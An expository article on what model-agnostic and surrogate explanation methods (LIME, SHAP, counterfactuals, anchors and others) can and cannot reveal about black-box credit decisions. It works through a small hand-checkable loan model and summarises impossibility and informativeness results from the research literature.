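# What model-agnostic and proxy explanations can and cannot establish about black-box decisions

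## How a black-box model is explained from outside

Many organisations make decisions about people using predictive models that no one can follow by reading them. Explaining such a model from outside means feeding it inputs, recording its outputs and describing the pattern in a form a person can use: a set of scores, a short rule, a sentence about what would have changed the result, or a simpler model that imitates the original. Computer scientists have published such methods since at least the 1990s, and financial firms now rely on several of them. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for regulators, cites a survey of British financial institutions in which the most widely used methods were feature importance and SHAP, both of which score a model's inputs.

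Credit is the usual example. A lender uses a model to score an application and refuses the applicant. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three things the applicant may want from an explanation: to understand why the decision was made, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a different answer next time. What the law requires the lender to tell her is a separate question. The lender's own reviewer must decide whether to let the score stand, so he needs to know whether the model behaved sensibly on her file. A regulator usually cares less about one file than about the thousands like it, and wants to know, for example, whether the model relies on race.

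An explanation that helps one person can be useless to another. Income may be the model's most important input across all customers and still have nothing to do with why a particular applicant was rejected. Likewise, the reason for her rejection is weak evidence of how the model treats everyone else. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own method. They expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

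### Black boxes, and who stands outside them

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for a human to understand or proprietary. Whether a model is a black box therefore depends on who is looking at it. A five-line scoring rule on a vendor's server is a black box to the bank that rents it, while a neural network is one even to the engineers who trained it. The network need not be large. Wachter and colleagues built a toy network with 40 neurons for their experiments, and it had 941 weights, too many interlocking numbers to convey to anybody. Secrecy also limits understanding in practice. In a British survey cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half the respondents reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because third parties had supplied the models.

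A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after the model has been built. The procedure is model-agnostic if it only needs to submit inputs to the model and read its outputs. The same tool then works on neural networks, forests of decision trees and future types of model, and a buyer can use it to compare rival products. However, its explanations are based only on the queries someone chose to make. The alternative is an interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or an additive score, which a person can read directly.

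Explanations also differ in scope, with local ones concerning a single decision and global ones concerning the model's overall behaviour. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that developers, validators and regulators mostly want global explanations, while customers mostly want local ones.

### A loan model small enough to check by hand

A hypothetical model, far simpler than any a lender would use, has two inputs. A is 1 if the applicant has a stable income and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if she has no missed payments on her record and 0 otherwise. The inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a quarter of applicants have each combination. With the inputs written as (A,B), the model gives 20 points at (0,0), 30 at (0,1), 50 at (1,0) and 100 at (1,1). The lender approves anyone with 60 or more. The refused applicant has a stable income but has missed a payment, so her inputs are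 (1,0) and she scores 50.

Even this small model is awkward to explain because its inputs interact. A clean record adds 10 points for someone without a stable income and 50 for someone with one. No single number for its effect is right for both people, so every method has to handle the difference somehow.

A partial dependence plot, the bluntest way to explain a model from outside, sets one input to the same value for everyone, leaves the other inputs alone, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for each value. The average output here rises from 25 to 75 for stable income and from 35 to 65 for a clean record. *Global Model-Agnostic Methods*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, classes partial dependence plots among the methods that describe average behaviour. The average can hide large differences between groups, as it does for stable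 income, where the 50-point rise combines a 30-point rise among people who have missed a payment with a 70-point rise among people who have not. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warns about this in *Annexe 3*, its catalogue of explanation methods and their limits. It suggests adding a curve for each individual, which would show the 30-point and 70-point rises separately.

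Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on one input. Partial dependence does not show this, as *Introduction to Feature Importance* by Dankers, Kronseder and Wagner points out. The lecture slides *Permutation Feature Importance (PFI)* describe the procedure and credit it to the statistician Leo Breiman. The analyst shuffles the input's values across the test cases so that they no longer carry information, records how much the model's prediction error grows, repeats the shuffle several times and averages the increase. Prediction error is measured against actual outcomes, so an outsider needs repayment records as well as access to the model. The constructed lender has no such records, and a refused applicant would not have them either.

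### Global proxies, and what fidelity measures

A proxy model, or surrogate, is a simple model that people train to imitate a complex one and then interpret in its place. *Surrogate Models*, a Society of Actuaries guide for insurers, describes three steps: training the black box; running a new dataset through it and keeping the predictions; and training an interpretable model on that dataset, using those predictions as the target instead of the real outcomes. Anyone who can query the black box can carry out the last two steps.

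Craven and Shavlik's mid-1990s paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes TREPAN, an early algorithm that queries a neural network to turn it into a decision tree. Ordinary tree-growing runs short of data lower in the tree because each split divides the remaining examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating new cases at each branch that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far, and having the network label them, so that every split is based on at least 1,000 cases. It grows the tree where the gain is likely to be greatest, ranking each branch by the share of cases that reach it times the share of those on which the tree and network still disagree. In the experiments it stopped at 15 internal nodes to keep the tree readable.

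Craven and Shavlik judged the trees partly by fidelity, the general term for how closely a proxy or explanation matches what the model does. They measured it as the percentage of test cases on which the tree and the network give the same classification. It ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% across four problems. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which is how often the tree gives the correct answer. On a DNA task, where fidelity was lowest, the tree agreed with the correct answer 87.6% of the time but with the network only 85.7% of the time.

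Now fit a proxy to the loan model. The least-squares linear formula is

proxy score = 10 + 50A + 30B.

The proxy's coefficients are the average effects from the partial dependence plots. Its fit can be measured with R², the share of the variance in the model's scores that the proxy explains. The ICO's catalogue recommends R² as a good quantitative measure of how accurately a surrogate approximates the original. The squared distances of the model's four scores from their mean of 50 add up to 3,800. The proxy misses each score by 10 points, so its squared errors add up to 400. R² is therefore 1 − 400/3,800, or 89%, which would look respectable in a validation report.

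| Applicant (A,B) | Model's score | Model's decision | Proxy's score | Proxy's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 20 | refuse | 10 | refuse |
| (0,1) | 30 | refuse | 40 | refuse |
| (1,0) | 50 | refuse | 60 | approve |
| (1,1) | 100 | approve | 90 | approve |

The proxy gives the refused applicant 60 points and approves her, so any explanation of her case drawn from its formula describes an approval that never happened. Because a linear formula has to award everyone the same 30 points for a clean record, it understates how much the missed payment counted against her, and in her case the error is enough to move her across the cut-off.

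The 89% describes scores across the whole population, not the applicant's own score. The proxy looks worse when measured on decisions. It agrees with the model in three cases out of four, and the model turned down half of the people the proxy approves. Other measures would miss the problem entirely. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, which is agreement between predictions, from internal fidelity, which a model-agnostic test measures by comparing how the two models rank their inputs. The loan model and its proxy both rank stable income first by average effect, and their rankings match perfectly even though the applicant still gets the wrong answer.

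Published figures are similar to the constructed one. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) reports that simple trees agreed with a deep network on 87.6% to 91.0% of predictions across six datasets, with an average of 89%. (This 89% is a share of matching predictions, so it is not comparable with the 89% of variance above.) The paper concludes that the tree is trustworthy as an explanatory tool "in most cases". That conclusion is fair, but the tree and the network disagreed on about one example in nine, and a person concerned with a single decision cannot tell from the average whether hers is one of them. Running both models on her case is an easy way to find out. This check detects a proxy that gives a different decision from the network, but not one that reaches the same decision in a different way.

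A proxy can still be faithful. A tree with two questions, approving only people who have both a stable income and a clean record, reproduces every decision of the loan model. Such a tree is easy to find when there are two inputs, but with two hundred it may need thousands of branches, too many for anyone to read. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) treats this as a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage (the part of the input space that the proxy is meant to describe). A simple proxy can become faithful again if it covers less. For instance, the formula 20 + 30A reproduces the loan model's scores exactly for people who have missed a payment, but they are only half the population.

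### LIME: a proxy for one neighbourhood

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, takes that bargain to its end and fits a new proxy for every decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start by describing the case in components that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or the patches of a photograph, whatever the model itself works on. LIME makes thousands of altered copies in which some components are missing at random and submits each copy to the model. It then weights each copy by its closeness to the original and fits a linear formula to the model's answers, allowing only a handful of components to have non-zero coefficients. Those coefficients are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

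$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr),$$

where $f$ is the black box, $x$ the case, $z$ an altered copy, $D$ a measure of distance and $\sigma$ the width of the neighbourhood.

LIME can be very effective at exposing a model that has learned to rely on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. The LIME explanations consisted largely of words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was relying on message headers, which could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

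For the refused loan applicant there are only four possible cases, so no sampling is necessary. Suppose that each changed input halves a case's weight. Her own case then has a weight of 1, each case that differs in one input has a weight of a half, and the case that differs in both has a weight of a quarter. The weighted fit is roughly 11 + 43A + 37B. It gives her 54 points and refuses her, so the local proxy reproduces the model's decision about her, which the global proxy got wrong. In exchange, it fits worse elsewhere, giving 48 points to the applicant at (0,1), to whom the model gives 30.

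The choice of a half was arbitrary, however. If each changed input cuts the weight to a quarter instead, the fit becomes roughly 14 + 38A + 42B, and the clean record outranks the stable income. The model and the applicant are the same, but the narrower neighbourhood would give her a different idea of what mattered most. The ICO lists this among LIME's unresolved problems, noting that it remains unclear how to define the neighbourhood and that small changes in its scale can produce widely diverging explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also shows that fitting a LIME explanation adds several sources of uncertainty to any already in the model.

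Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two further limits. First, the chosen components cannot express some of a model's behaviour. For example, the presence or absence of patches cannot explain why a model calls sepia photographs "retro". Second, if the model is sharply non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing the user that estimate with the explanation. The loan applicant could use it to judge how closely the explanation matches the model's behaviour near their case.

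### SHAP: sharing out the score

SHAP belongs to the feature attributions, methods that give every input a score for its contribution to an output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from a problem in game theory: how to divide a team's winnings when the members are worth more together than apart. The SHAP value of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

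Here $F$ is the set of all $p$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest are unknown. The bracket is therefore how much the expected score changes when input $j$ becomes known and the inputs in $S$ are already known. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $j$.

Two inputs can be revealed in two orders. Before either is known, the applicant's expected score is the population average, 50. If her stable income is revealed first, the expected score rises by 25 to 75, and the missed payment then lowers it by 25 to 50. If the missed payment is revealed first, the expected score falls by 15 to 35, and the stable income then raises it by 15 to 50. Averaging the two orders gives +20 for stable income and −20 for the missed payment.

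These numbers are correct but easy to misread. They add up to the difference between her score and the average, which is zero because her score is average. The lender refused her because she was 10 points short of 60, and the explanation doesn't show that shortfall. The −20 also doesn't predict what she would gain with a clean record, which would raise her score by 50. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote sample wording for insurers that turns SHAP values into percentages, with driving history having a "40% impact" on a premium. Calculating such percentages for the loan applicant would require dropping the signs, which would attribute half of the refusal to each input even though one of them raised her score.

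The case for SHAP rests on a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee consider all explanations that write the output as a base value plus one term per input, and require three properties. The terms must add up to the actual output (local accuracy). An absent input must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that an input's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, its score must not fall (consistency). Only the formula above satisfies all three. LIME with its usual settings does not, because its weights are chosen by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make LIME's regression compute SHAP values, and the resulting procedure, Kernel SHAP, is the model-agnostic version of SHAP.

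The theorem takes $v$ as given, but people have to choose it. A model cannot run with inputs missing, so something must fill the gaps. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by filling them from people who share the applicant's known values, then allow the simplification of treating the inputs as independent. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how much such explanations can reveal about complex models. It uses the common "interventional" version of SHAP, which fills each gap from the whole population. The two versions agree when income and payment record are independent. Suppose instead that 40% of applicants have both a good income and a clean payment record, 40% have neither, and 10% have each of the mixed combinations. The average score is then 56. Filling the gaps from the whole population gives the applicant +17 for income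 and −23 for the missed payment, while filling them from people who share her known values gives +29 and −35. Both pairs satisfy the theorem for their own $v$. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026), a survey of exact methods, notes that this choice has a substantial impact on the attributions. A list of SHAP values alone does not show which choice the lender made.

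The formula runs over every subset of inputs, and a model with 30 inputs has more than a billion subsets, so Kernel SHAP adds a further approximation by estimating the values from a sample of subsets. A variant called TreeSHAP quickly computes exact values for decision trees and forests, for one particular choice of $v$, but it uses the structure of the trees and so requires access to the model's internals.

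### Counterfactuals: any flip, or the smallest one

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The explanation doesn't refer to how the model works inside, which they consider its main advantage. For the constructed applicant, the only counterfactual is B = 1 (no missed payment), which would have given her a score of 100.

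If the missed payment is an error in the records, the counterfactual identifies it, and she has grounds to contest the refusal. If she did miss the payment, she cannot undo it, and the explanation offers no advice. It also leaves out her income, because her income did not need to change. Without that income, however, the model would have refused her even with a clean record, since it gives 30 points at (0,1).

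Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that race affected the decision, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They trained their 941-weight network to predict law students' first-year grades from an entrance exam score, earlier grades and race, using data known to produce bias against black students. For each of five students, they then looked for changes that would give an average prediction. The counterfactuals for the two black students included a change of race, while those for the three white students did not, although the same network scored everyone.

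To find a counterfactual $x'$ for a case $x$, Wachter and colleagues minimise

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

The first term penalises missing the desired output $y'$, and the second penalises distance from the real case. The search raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$, restarts from several random points, and returns the best result or a few different ones. Which result counts as closest depends on the choice of distance $d$. With plain squared distance, and race held to its two permitted values, the search proposed an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. For the same students and network, when the distance was the sum of absolute changes, each divided by that input's typical spread, the search changed only the exam score, plus race for the black students.

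Günther and colleagues call any case with a different outcome a weak counterfactual and the nearest such case, by the chosen distance measure, a strong one. They observe that the heuristic searches used in practice do not guarantee a strong counterfactual. Suppose a loan applicant would be approved with an income of £45,000, but the search returns £60,000. It is true that she would have got the loan with £60,000, but she may spend years trying to earn an extra £15,000 that she did not need. Vidal and Ferry report that gradient-based searches can "spectacularly overshoot" and can also fail to return a feasible counterfactual when one exists.

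Exact solvers can find the closest counterfactual and prove that no closer one exists, but they need the model's full description. The analyst writes the model into an optimisation problem, which for a forest of decision trees means encoding every branch of every tree. The analyst can also add conditions, such as requiring that the applicant's age not fall and that the proposed case resemble a real person. An outsider who finds by querying that the decision flips at £45,000 cannot rule out a flip at £41,000 without testing it. The lender can therefore compute the provably closest counterfactual, as can a regulator with the power to demand the model, but the applicant has to take it on trust.

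### Anchors: rules with a stated reach

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, later argued in *Anchors* (2018) that its explanations don't show where they stop applying. Their example is a model that judges the sentiment of film reviews. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME correctly gives the word "not" a positive weight. A reader who assumes the same for another review will go wrong, because "not" usually counts against a film.

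An anchor is an if-then rule chosen so that, as long as its conditions are met, changes to the other inputs almost never alter the prediction. Its precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the case being explained, and its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule. For the film review, the anchor is the presence of both "not" and "bad".

The search begins with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. For each candidate rule, it generates cases that satisfy the rule, submits them to the model and counts how often the outcome stays the same. It uses most of its queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It stops when the counts show with enough confidence that precision has reached a set level, 95% in the paper's examples. For the loan model, one condition is enough. The empty rule has a precision of 75%, since the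 model refuses three applicants in four. Adding "has a stable income" lowers precision to 50%, while adding "has missed a payment" raises it to 100%. The anchor for the refused applicant is therefore that anyone who has missed a payment is refused. Its coverage is 50%, because half of all applicants have missed a payment. This is the plainest explanation she could get, but it doesn't cover applicants who haven't missed a payment.

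Ribeiro and colleagues found rules of a similar form in real lending data. For a model that predicted whether Lending Club loans would go bad, a FICO credit score of 649 or less was enough to anchor the prediction "bad loan". For scores in the middle range, the rule for a good loan also needed the loan amount.

Precision depends on the cases that the method generates as well as on the model. If 95 of every 100 people with a stable income had missed a payment, the rule "has a stable income, therefore refused" would have a precision of 95% and qualify as an anchor, even though a stable income raises everybody's score. Vidal and Ferry describe a stricter kind of explanation, the abductive explanation, which is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the outcome for every possible value of the remaining inputs. It would exclude this rule, but like the smallest counterfactual, it requires a mathematical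 description of the model.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, also notes practical limits in its guide to the technique. The method has to divide continuous inputs such as income into bands, checking a rule's precision takes many queries, and for a complicated model the search may find no rule that meets the required precision. Ribeiro and colleagues add that anchors may have to be longer for cases near a decision boundary, which in lending are the applicants who just missed the cut-off.

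## What has been proved about explanations of complex models

For the refused applicant in the loan model, SHAP gave +20 for her stable income and −20 for her missed payment, and the counterfactual explanation was that she would have got the loan with a clean record. Suppose she wants to know whether the lender would approve her brother, who has a clean record but no stable income. The loan model refuses him, but she cannot work this out from these explanations, because a different model would have given her the same ones and approved him.

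We call this the record-only model because its decisions depend only on the payment record. As before, A is 1 for a stable income, B is 1 for a clean record, and each of the four combinations of A and B describes a quarter of applicants.

| Applicant (A,B) | Loan model | Record-only model |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 20, refuse | 0, refuse |
| (0,1), the brother | 30, refuse | 70, approve |
| (1,0), the applicant | 50, refuse | 50, refuse |
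| (1,1) | 100, approve | 80, approve |

Both models give her 50 points, and both have an average score of 50. Under the record-only model, revealing her stable income first raises the expected score from 50 to 65, the mean of 50 and 80, and the missed payment then lowers it by 15. In the other order, the missed payment lowers the expected score from 50 to 25, the mean of 0 and 50, and the income then raises it by 25. The income therefore gets the average of 15 and 25, which is +20, and the missed payment gets −20. These are the same SHAP values as under the loan model. Her nearest counterfactual is again a clean record, which would raise her score to 80. The anchor is also the same, because both models refuse everyone who has missed a payment.

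Like the applicant, the lender's reviewer sees +20 for income and may reasonably suppose that income affects who gets a loan. But in the record-only model, income affects scores and never a decision. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) recounts a more serious finding by Huang and Marques-Silva that, for some classifiers, exact SHAP scores rank inputs with no influence on a prediction above those with the most influence.

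Her explanation does limit what the model's other scores can be. Her two SHAP values add up to zero, so the average score must equal her own, 50. Her SHAP value for income is a quarter of the gap between the scores at (1,1) and (0,0), so that gap must be 80. If the model gives $s$ points at (0,0), it must give $80+s$ at (1,1) and $70-2s$ to her brother. Scores range from 0 to 100, so $s$ can be anything from 0 to 20. She can conclude that a clean record would have given her a score of at least 80, but only that her brother scores between 30 and 70, so she can't tell whether he reaches the cut-off of 60.

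LIME would distinguish these two models. With the weights used earlier, it gives income 37 points and the clean record 43 for the record-only model, and the reverse for the loan model. But this works because there are only four possible cases. A model with 30 yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion, and a linear formula summarises them in at most 31 numbers.

### A definition of an informative explanation

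Günther and colleagues, who first posted their paper in August 2025 and revised it in November 2026, turn this kind of example into a general test. They start with what the recipient already knows about the model and write it as a class $\mathcal F$ of models that it might be, such as all decision trees or all linear formulas. The applicant's case is $x_0$, the lender's model is $f$, and the explanation is $\mathcal E(f,x_0)$. Once she has her score, some models in the class are no longer possible. The explanation may exclude more:

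$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},\qquad \mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}: \mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}.$$

To compare the two classes, draw a random sample $S$ of other applicants and list every combination of outputs that a model in each class could give them. Write these lists as $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S$ and $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S$. The explanation is informative if

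$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0,$$

that is, if there is some chance of drawing a sample on which the explanation excludes a combination that the score alone had left open. It is uninformative if this has probability zero. A method is fully uninformative for a class if, for every model in it and practically every applicant, its explanations are uninformative for samples of every size.

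An explanation that only repeats the applicant's score matches the model perfectly but rules out nothing, so fidelity is not enough to pass. Excluding some models is not enough either. A gradient explanation, for example, reports how steeply the score rises or falls as each input changes slightly. A decision tree's score is flat except where it jumps, so the gradient is zero for almost everyone. A zero gradient excludes trees that jump at exactly the applicant's position, but moving such a jump very slightly to one side gives a tree that is consistent with a zero gradient and treats everyone in the sample as before.

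In one respect, the definition is easy to satisfy. If $\mathcal F$ contains every table of four scores between 0 and 100, the applicant's SHAP values from the loan model count as informative because they rule out a score of 90 for her brother, even though they don't determine the decision about him. Günther and colleagues therefore call informativeness a necessary condition for a useful explanation, but by no means a sufficient one.

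In another respect the definition is strict, because an explanation gets credit only for what it rules out with certainty. An explanation that showed her brother was very unlikely to be approved, but didn't rule it out, would get no credit for that.

### What Günther and colleagues proved

Günther and colleagues applied the definition to four kinds of explanation. They assumed that the inputs are continuous numbers and that the provider computes every explanation exactly. "Known" in the table means known to the person who receives the explanation.

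| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions, even with a limit on steepness; all polynomials | functions with a known limit on steepness and on how fast the slope changes; polynomials with known limits on degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | trees of any depth; sums of one-input trees of any depth | trees up to a known depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | trees of any depth | trees up to a known depth |
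| Anchor with 100% precision | | trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | trees up to a known depth; functions with a known limit on steepness, if the provider also gives the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest counterfactual | | trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

The negative proofs all start with any model that gives the applicant's score and any finite sample of other people. They alter the model only at inputs that nobody in the sample has, until it produces the required explanation. If this is always possible, the explanation rules out nothing about how the model scores the people in the sample.

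A tiny change to a model's scores can reverse its gradient. Suppose a score rises by one point for every £1,000 of income, apart from ripples of less than a hundredth of a point. The ripples would be too small to notice on a graph of the scores, but the slope at an applicant's exact income may be steep and negative. Günther and colleagues show that gradients are informative for linear functions, where a slope and one score determine the whole line, but fully uninformative once such ripples are allowed. Limiting the steepness does not help, because the slope can still change from one permitted value to another over a very short distance.

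This result is less obvious for SHAP, which uses a much larger part of the model. An applicant's SHAP values depend on the average score and on the scores of cases that share at least one of her exact values. When inputs are continuous, a random sample almost surely contains nobody else who shares a value with her, such as an income of exactly £30,412.17. A deep enough tree can put each sampled person in a separate leaf so small that it contains no cases that share a value with her. The tree can then give the sampled people any scores without changing her SHAP values. Similarly, the brother in the two-model example shares neither of his sister's values, so his score affects her SHAP values only through the average.

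The result also applies to models whose score is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, which is the kind SHAP seems best suited to. In such a model, the SHAP value of income is exactly the applicant's income term minus the average income term. But if the income term can jump anywhere, its value at £30,413 cannot be inferred from its value at £30,412.

The theorem for deep trees assumes continuous inputs, but many credit records contain yes-or-no fields and short lists of categories, on which thousands of applicants share a value. The theorem does not apply directly to a model built only from such fields. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for a related class of models, those that are constant on the cells of a known grid, provided that applicants occur in every part of the grid. If two inputs always move together, so that all applicants lie along the diagonal, SHAP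 becomes uninformative again for grid models whose average score is known to be zero. The common version of SHAP also runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, and the scores for those combinations can be set to produce any desired SHAP values.

For an anchor with 95% precision, the alteration gives the sampled people any outcomes one likes and adjusts the rest of the region until 95% of it agrees with the applicant's outcome. Any particular person who satisfies the rule might be one of the exceptions. The strictness of the definition is most apparent here, because the theorem concerns only certainty. Knowing that 95% of people who meet a condition are refused allows sensible predictions about them, but it establishes nothing certain about any finite list of people. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future work.

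A counterfactual that may not be the nearest one reveals the model's outcome at only one point. If a lender says that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, and the model could be any continuous function, it might still refuse someone on £45,001.

### What makes an explanation informative

The positive results show which guarantees a provider would have to add. If a counterfactual is provably the nearest one, the applicant knows that the model refuses every case in the region closer to her own. A perfect anchor also gives a region where the outcome is certain. Both guarantees hold for trees of any depth, so they don't depend on the model being simple. But they are hard to obtain, because the first requires an exact solver with full access to the model, and the sampling behind ordinary anchors cannot certify the second.

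The alternative is to tell the recipient how complicated the model can be. Suppose that an income of £45,000 would give the applicant a score of 64, and that the score never changes by more than one point per £1,000 of income. Anyone who earns between £41,000 and £49,000 and otherwise matches the applicant then scores at least 60 and gets the loan. The single counterfactual now covers a range of people, but only because the lender has disclosed both the score at £45,000 and the limit on how fast the score can change with income.

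The argument for trees relies on counting. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, and so at most eight different scores. The applicant's own case uses one leaf, which leaves seven for other people. A counterfactual uses another and leaves six, so some combinations of seven scores are no longer possible. Ruling out these combinations satisfies the definition, but a customer would find it hard to use.

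Günther and colleagues also describe a way to improve the explanation without restricting the model in general: the provider states a radius around the applicant's case and a limit on how fast the explanation changes within it. For models with continuous and bounded slopes, a gradient explanation is informative with this guarantee but not without it. Someone still has to establish that the guarantee is true. A provider who did so would give the applicant more information than any of the usual software provides.

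Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that anchors do not overlap, because altering the model in another small place can satisfy each explanation. Companies often average SHAP values over thousands of customers to make up for the weakness of a single explanation. In a rich class, however, adding explanations to a list of decisions rules out nothing further with certainty. The decisions themselves do add information. After a thousand of them, an observer knows a thousand outputs, and repeated direct queries build on this.

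### Attribution as a test of a hypothesis

People usually want an explanation to answer a particular question, such as whether an applicant's score would rise if she earned a little more. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) treats answering such a question as a statistical test, in which someone looks at the attribution and answers yes or no. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering yes across all models for which yes is correct, and specificity is the lowest probability of answering no across all models for which no is correct.

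Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a large family of attribution methods, no test based on the attribution can do better than guessing. The test's sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 100%, which a person can match by ignoring the attribution. For example, flipping a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 50% each, and always answering yes gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

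The family consists of methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores and a base value add up to the model's output, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Linear means, roughly, that if a model is a sum of parts, its explanation is the sum of the parts' explanations. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a network's slopes along a path from a reference case to the case being explained, so it needs access to the network's internals.

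A small example shows why a SHAP value alone cannot establish whether more income would help an applicant. Take two models that add up a separate term for each input, and suppose that the applicant's income term is 10 points above the average in both, so SHAP gives income +10 in both. Another £1,000 would add 4 points in the rising model and subtract 4 in the falling model. The averages can still be equal if the income terms also differ slightly for people on much higher or lower incomes. Someone who sees only the +10 has to respond to both models in the same way. If she answers "more income would help" with probability $p$, she is right about the rising model with probability $p$ and about the falling model with probability $1-p$. These add up to 100% whatever rule she uses, so her average accuracy across the two models is 50%, the same as guessing.

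The construction works only if the model can behave one way near the applicant and another way among the people with whom the method compares her, and only if the question concerns its behaviour near her. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* calls the necessary class of models "moderately rich" and adds that neural networks easily satisfy the condition. Linear models do not, because their slope is the same everywhere.

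The result that SHAP is no better than guessing applies only to the worst case and only to some questions. A test might answer correctly for nearly every model a bank has ever trained and still have a worst-case total of 100%, because one matching pair of models is enough to produce that total. SHAP values answer some other questions exactly, such as how far a score lies from the average. In the loan example, they also established that a clean record would have raised the applicant's score by at least 80 points, but only because the class contained only tables of four scores.

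### When a small average SHAP value means that an input can go

When a regulator asks whether a model relies on some input, analysts often average the input's absolute SHAP values over many people. If the average is close to zero, they conclude that the input hardly matters. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this conclusion can be wrong even when the input's SHAP value is exactly zero for every person in the population.

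Their counterexample uses data that lie on a ring, and they found it with a linear program. A smaller one can be checked by hand. In it, a lender's model scores applicants on income and loan size. There are only four kinds of applicant, in equal numbers, and the table shows their scores in bold. The other five scores are for combinations of income and loan size that never occur.

| | Small loan | Medium loan | Large loan |
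|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 80 | **40** | 80 |
| Middle income | **50** | 50 | **50** |
| High income | 20 | **60** | 20 |

The average score is 50. Suppose a person with a high income wants a medium loan. If SHAP reveals her income first, it fills in the loan size from the whole population, where half the loans are medium and each of the other two sizes makes up a quarter. The expected score is then the average of 60 and 20, which is 40, so income contributes −10. If SHAP reveals the loan size first, the expected score stays at 50, and her income then adds 10. The average contribution of income is zero. For a person with a low income, the contributions are +10 and −10, which also average zero, and for people with middle incomes both are zero. Income therefore has a SHAP value of zero for every real applicant. Yet with a cut-off of 60, income alone decides who gets a loan among the half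 of the population who want a medium one.

The zeros come from the five scores for cases that match no one in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore propose including such cases in the average. The analyst shuffles each column of the data separately, so that any income can appear with any loan size, and computes SHAP values on the shuffled table. In the example, a quarter of the shuffled cases fall in the corners, where income's SHAP value is +20 or −20, so its average size rises from 0 to 5. The method is easy to apply because it changes only the data, not the SHAP software.

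With this change they can prove that small values are meaningful. If an input's SHAP value is zero for every combination in the extended population, the model does not depend on that input there, and the converse also holds. For values that are small but not zero, let the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, let $d$ be the number of inputs, and let the average size of the SHAP value over the shuffled population $\mu^*$ be at most $\epsilon$. Then there is a function $g$ that ignores the input and satisfies

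$$\int \bigl(f(x)-g(x)\bigr)^2\,d\mu^*(x)<d^2\epsilon.$$

A similar bound has been proved for Kernel SHAP, the usual way to approximate SHAP values, with an extra term for sampling error. It holds whether or not Kernel SHAP comes close to the true SHAP values, which is useful because no one had a guarantee that it does.

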